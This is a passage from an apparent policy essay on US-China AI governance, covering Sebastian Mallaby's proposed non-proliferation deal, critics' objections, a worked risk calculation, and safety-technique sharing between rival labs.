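Closed spheres would remove some of that pressure, because a customer could not turn to the rival. But Indonesia and Kazakhstan would resist closed spheres more than any other kind. Such governments might accept open spheres, but policing those would require common minimum safeguards, which Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate even if they never divided the market.

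### Mallaby's non-proliferation proposal

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has proposed that the United States and China stop dangerous AI from spreading, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. He supported the American chip controls in 2023. After about 30 conversations during an eight-day visit to China, he concluded that the controls had slowed China by only about six months and that more Chinese experts cared about safety than Washington assumed.

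In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, Mallaby separated the risk that the United States and China use AI against each other from the risk that criminals and terrorists get hold of powerful models. He would leave the first mainly to deterrence, with some limits on the arms race, and he thinks both governments want to prevent the second.

His plan would work as follows:

1. Washington and Beijing would agree on common safety standards.
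2. Each government would review its own companies' models before release and control how they were released, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.
3. Neither would allow developers to publish the weights of powerful models.
4. Other countries would have to join, because none has an independent technology stack.

Mallaby would keep the chip controls at first, but he thinks loosening them would be worth considering if Beijing wanted that as part of the deal. He does not propose to divide the world's markets, but the fourth step relies on the same dependence that makes a sphere of influence possible. Even France's Mistral would probably need American chips to train its next model.

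Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School objects that the good and bad uses of AI are harder to separate than those of nuclear technology, so it would be difficult to define what a treaty prohibits. Mallaby's plan avoids part of this problem by controlling the release of whole models instead of particular uses, but it would deny a free and useful model to Sorania as well as to the terrorists.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls at the White House, thinks China would take advantage of any deal. He also expects the controls to matter more as AI needs more computing power, so Washington would be trading away a growing advantage. If he is right, Mallaby's concession would let China catch up in return for promises that are hard to check.

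Mallaby admits that his evidence about Chinese intentions is fairly weak. He met people who had come to discuss his book, and his own translator warned him that the Communist Party was mostly interested in going faster. One Chinese chief executive told him he was unsure how much longer his company could keep publishing its models' weights. That is consistent with Reuters' August report, but a company may also close a model to make more money from it.

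The interviewer also asked Mallaby why Washington would need an agreement if China has its own reasons to restrict dangerous models. Mallaby replied that Beijing might restrict a powerful hacking model at home but still let open-weight versions go abroad, because they would disrupt Western networks more than Chinese ones. An agreement would have to cover exports as well as domestic use.

An AI treaty would also have to compensate the countries that lost access. The nuclear treaty offered help with civilian energy to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty would probably need to guarantee cheap access to good models that neither patron could cut off for political reasons. Accepting a larger Chinese market for cloud services might help persuade Beijing to give up open release, but it would not give Sorania that guarantee.

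### Danger inside the two countries

Most of these arrangements concern misuse, but loss of control could begin at a developer in San Francisco or Beijing before any foreign customer had access to the model. If Washington stopped objecting to Huawei's network in Kenya, that would not make either developer safer.

Suppose, using invented figures, that American developers have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year and Chinese developers have an independent 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6 per cent. Halving the American risk lowers it to 5.5 per cent, while halving the Chinese risk lowers it to 3.5 per cent. Americans would therefore gain more from safer Chinese laboratories than from safer American ones. If the figures were reversed, the Chinese would gain more from safer American laboratories.

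Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and that the most important decisions will be made within each country. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", the two governments can still share ways of detecting and reducing dangerous capabilities. He suggests that Washington would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

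Sharing of this kind needs very little bargaining and almost no enforcement, because each country adopts a technique for its own protection. It needs some contact between experts but does not depend on trust. However, it cannot make either side slow down. A government that fears losing its lead may refuse a safety measure that would delay a new model by six months, even if it fully understands the danger. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that this fear already affects American policy.

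Dividing foreign markets would do little to remove that fear. Each government wants the best AI for its own armed forces and economy, and would still want it if its rival dominated Indonesia's cloud market. Revenue from a protected sphere could even help developers train larger models sooner. A settlement might calm relations enough to make a mutual delay easier to discuss, but that benefit is speculative, and a dispute over who had crossed an unwritten boundary could easily cancel it.

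Foreign data centres are the main exception. A company could train a powerful model on rented processors in Malaysia or the Gulf, beyond the reach of American or Chinese inspectors. Any limit on training would have to cover those sites, and a clear division into spheres would at least settle which power was responsible for inspecting each one. But in Johor, where a Malaysian owner may rent American chips to a Chinese company, Washington and Beijing would first have to agree which sphere the data centre belonged to.
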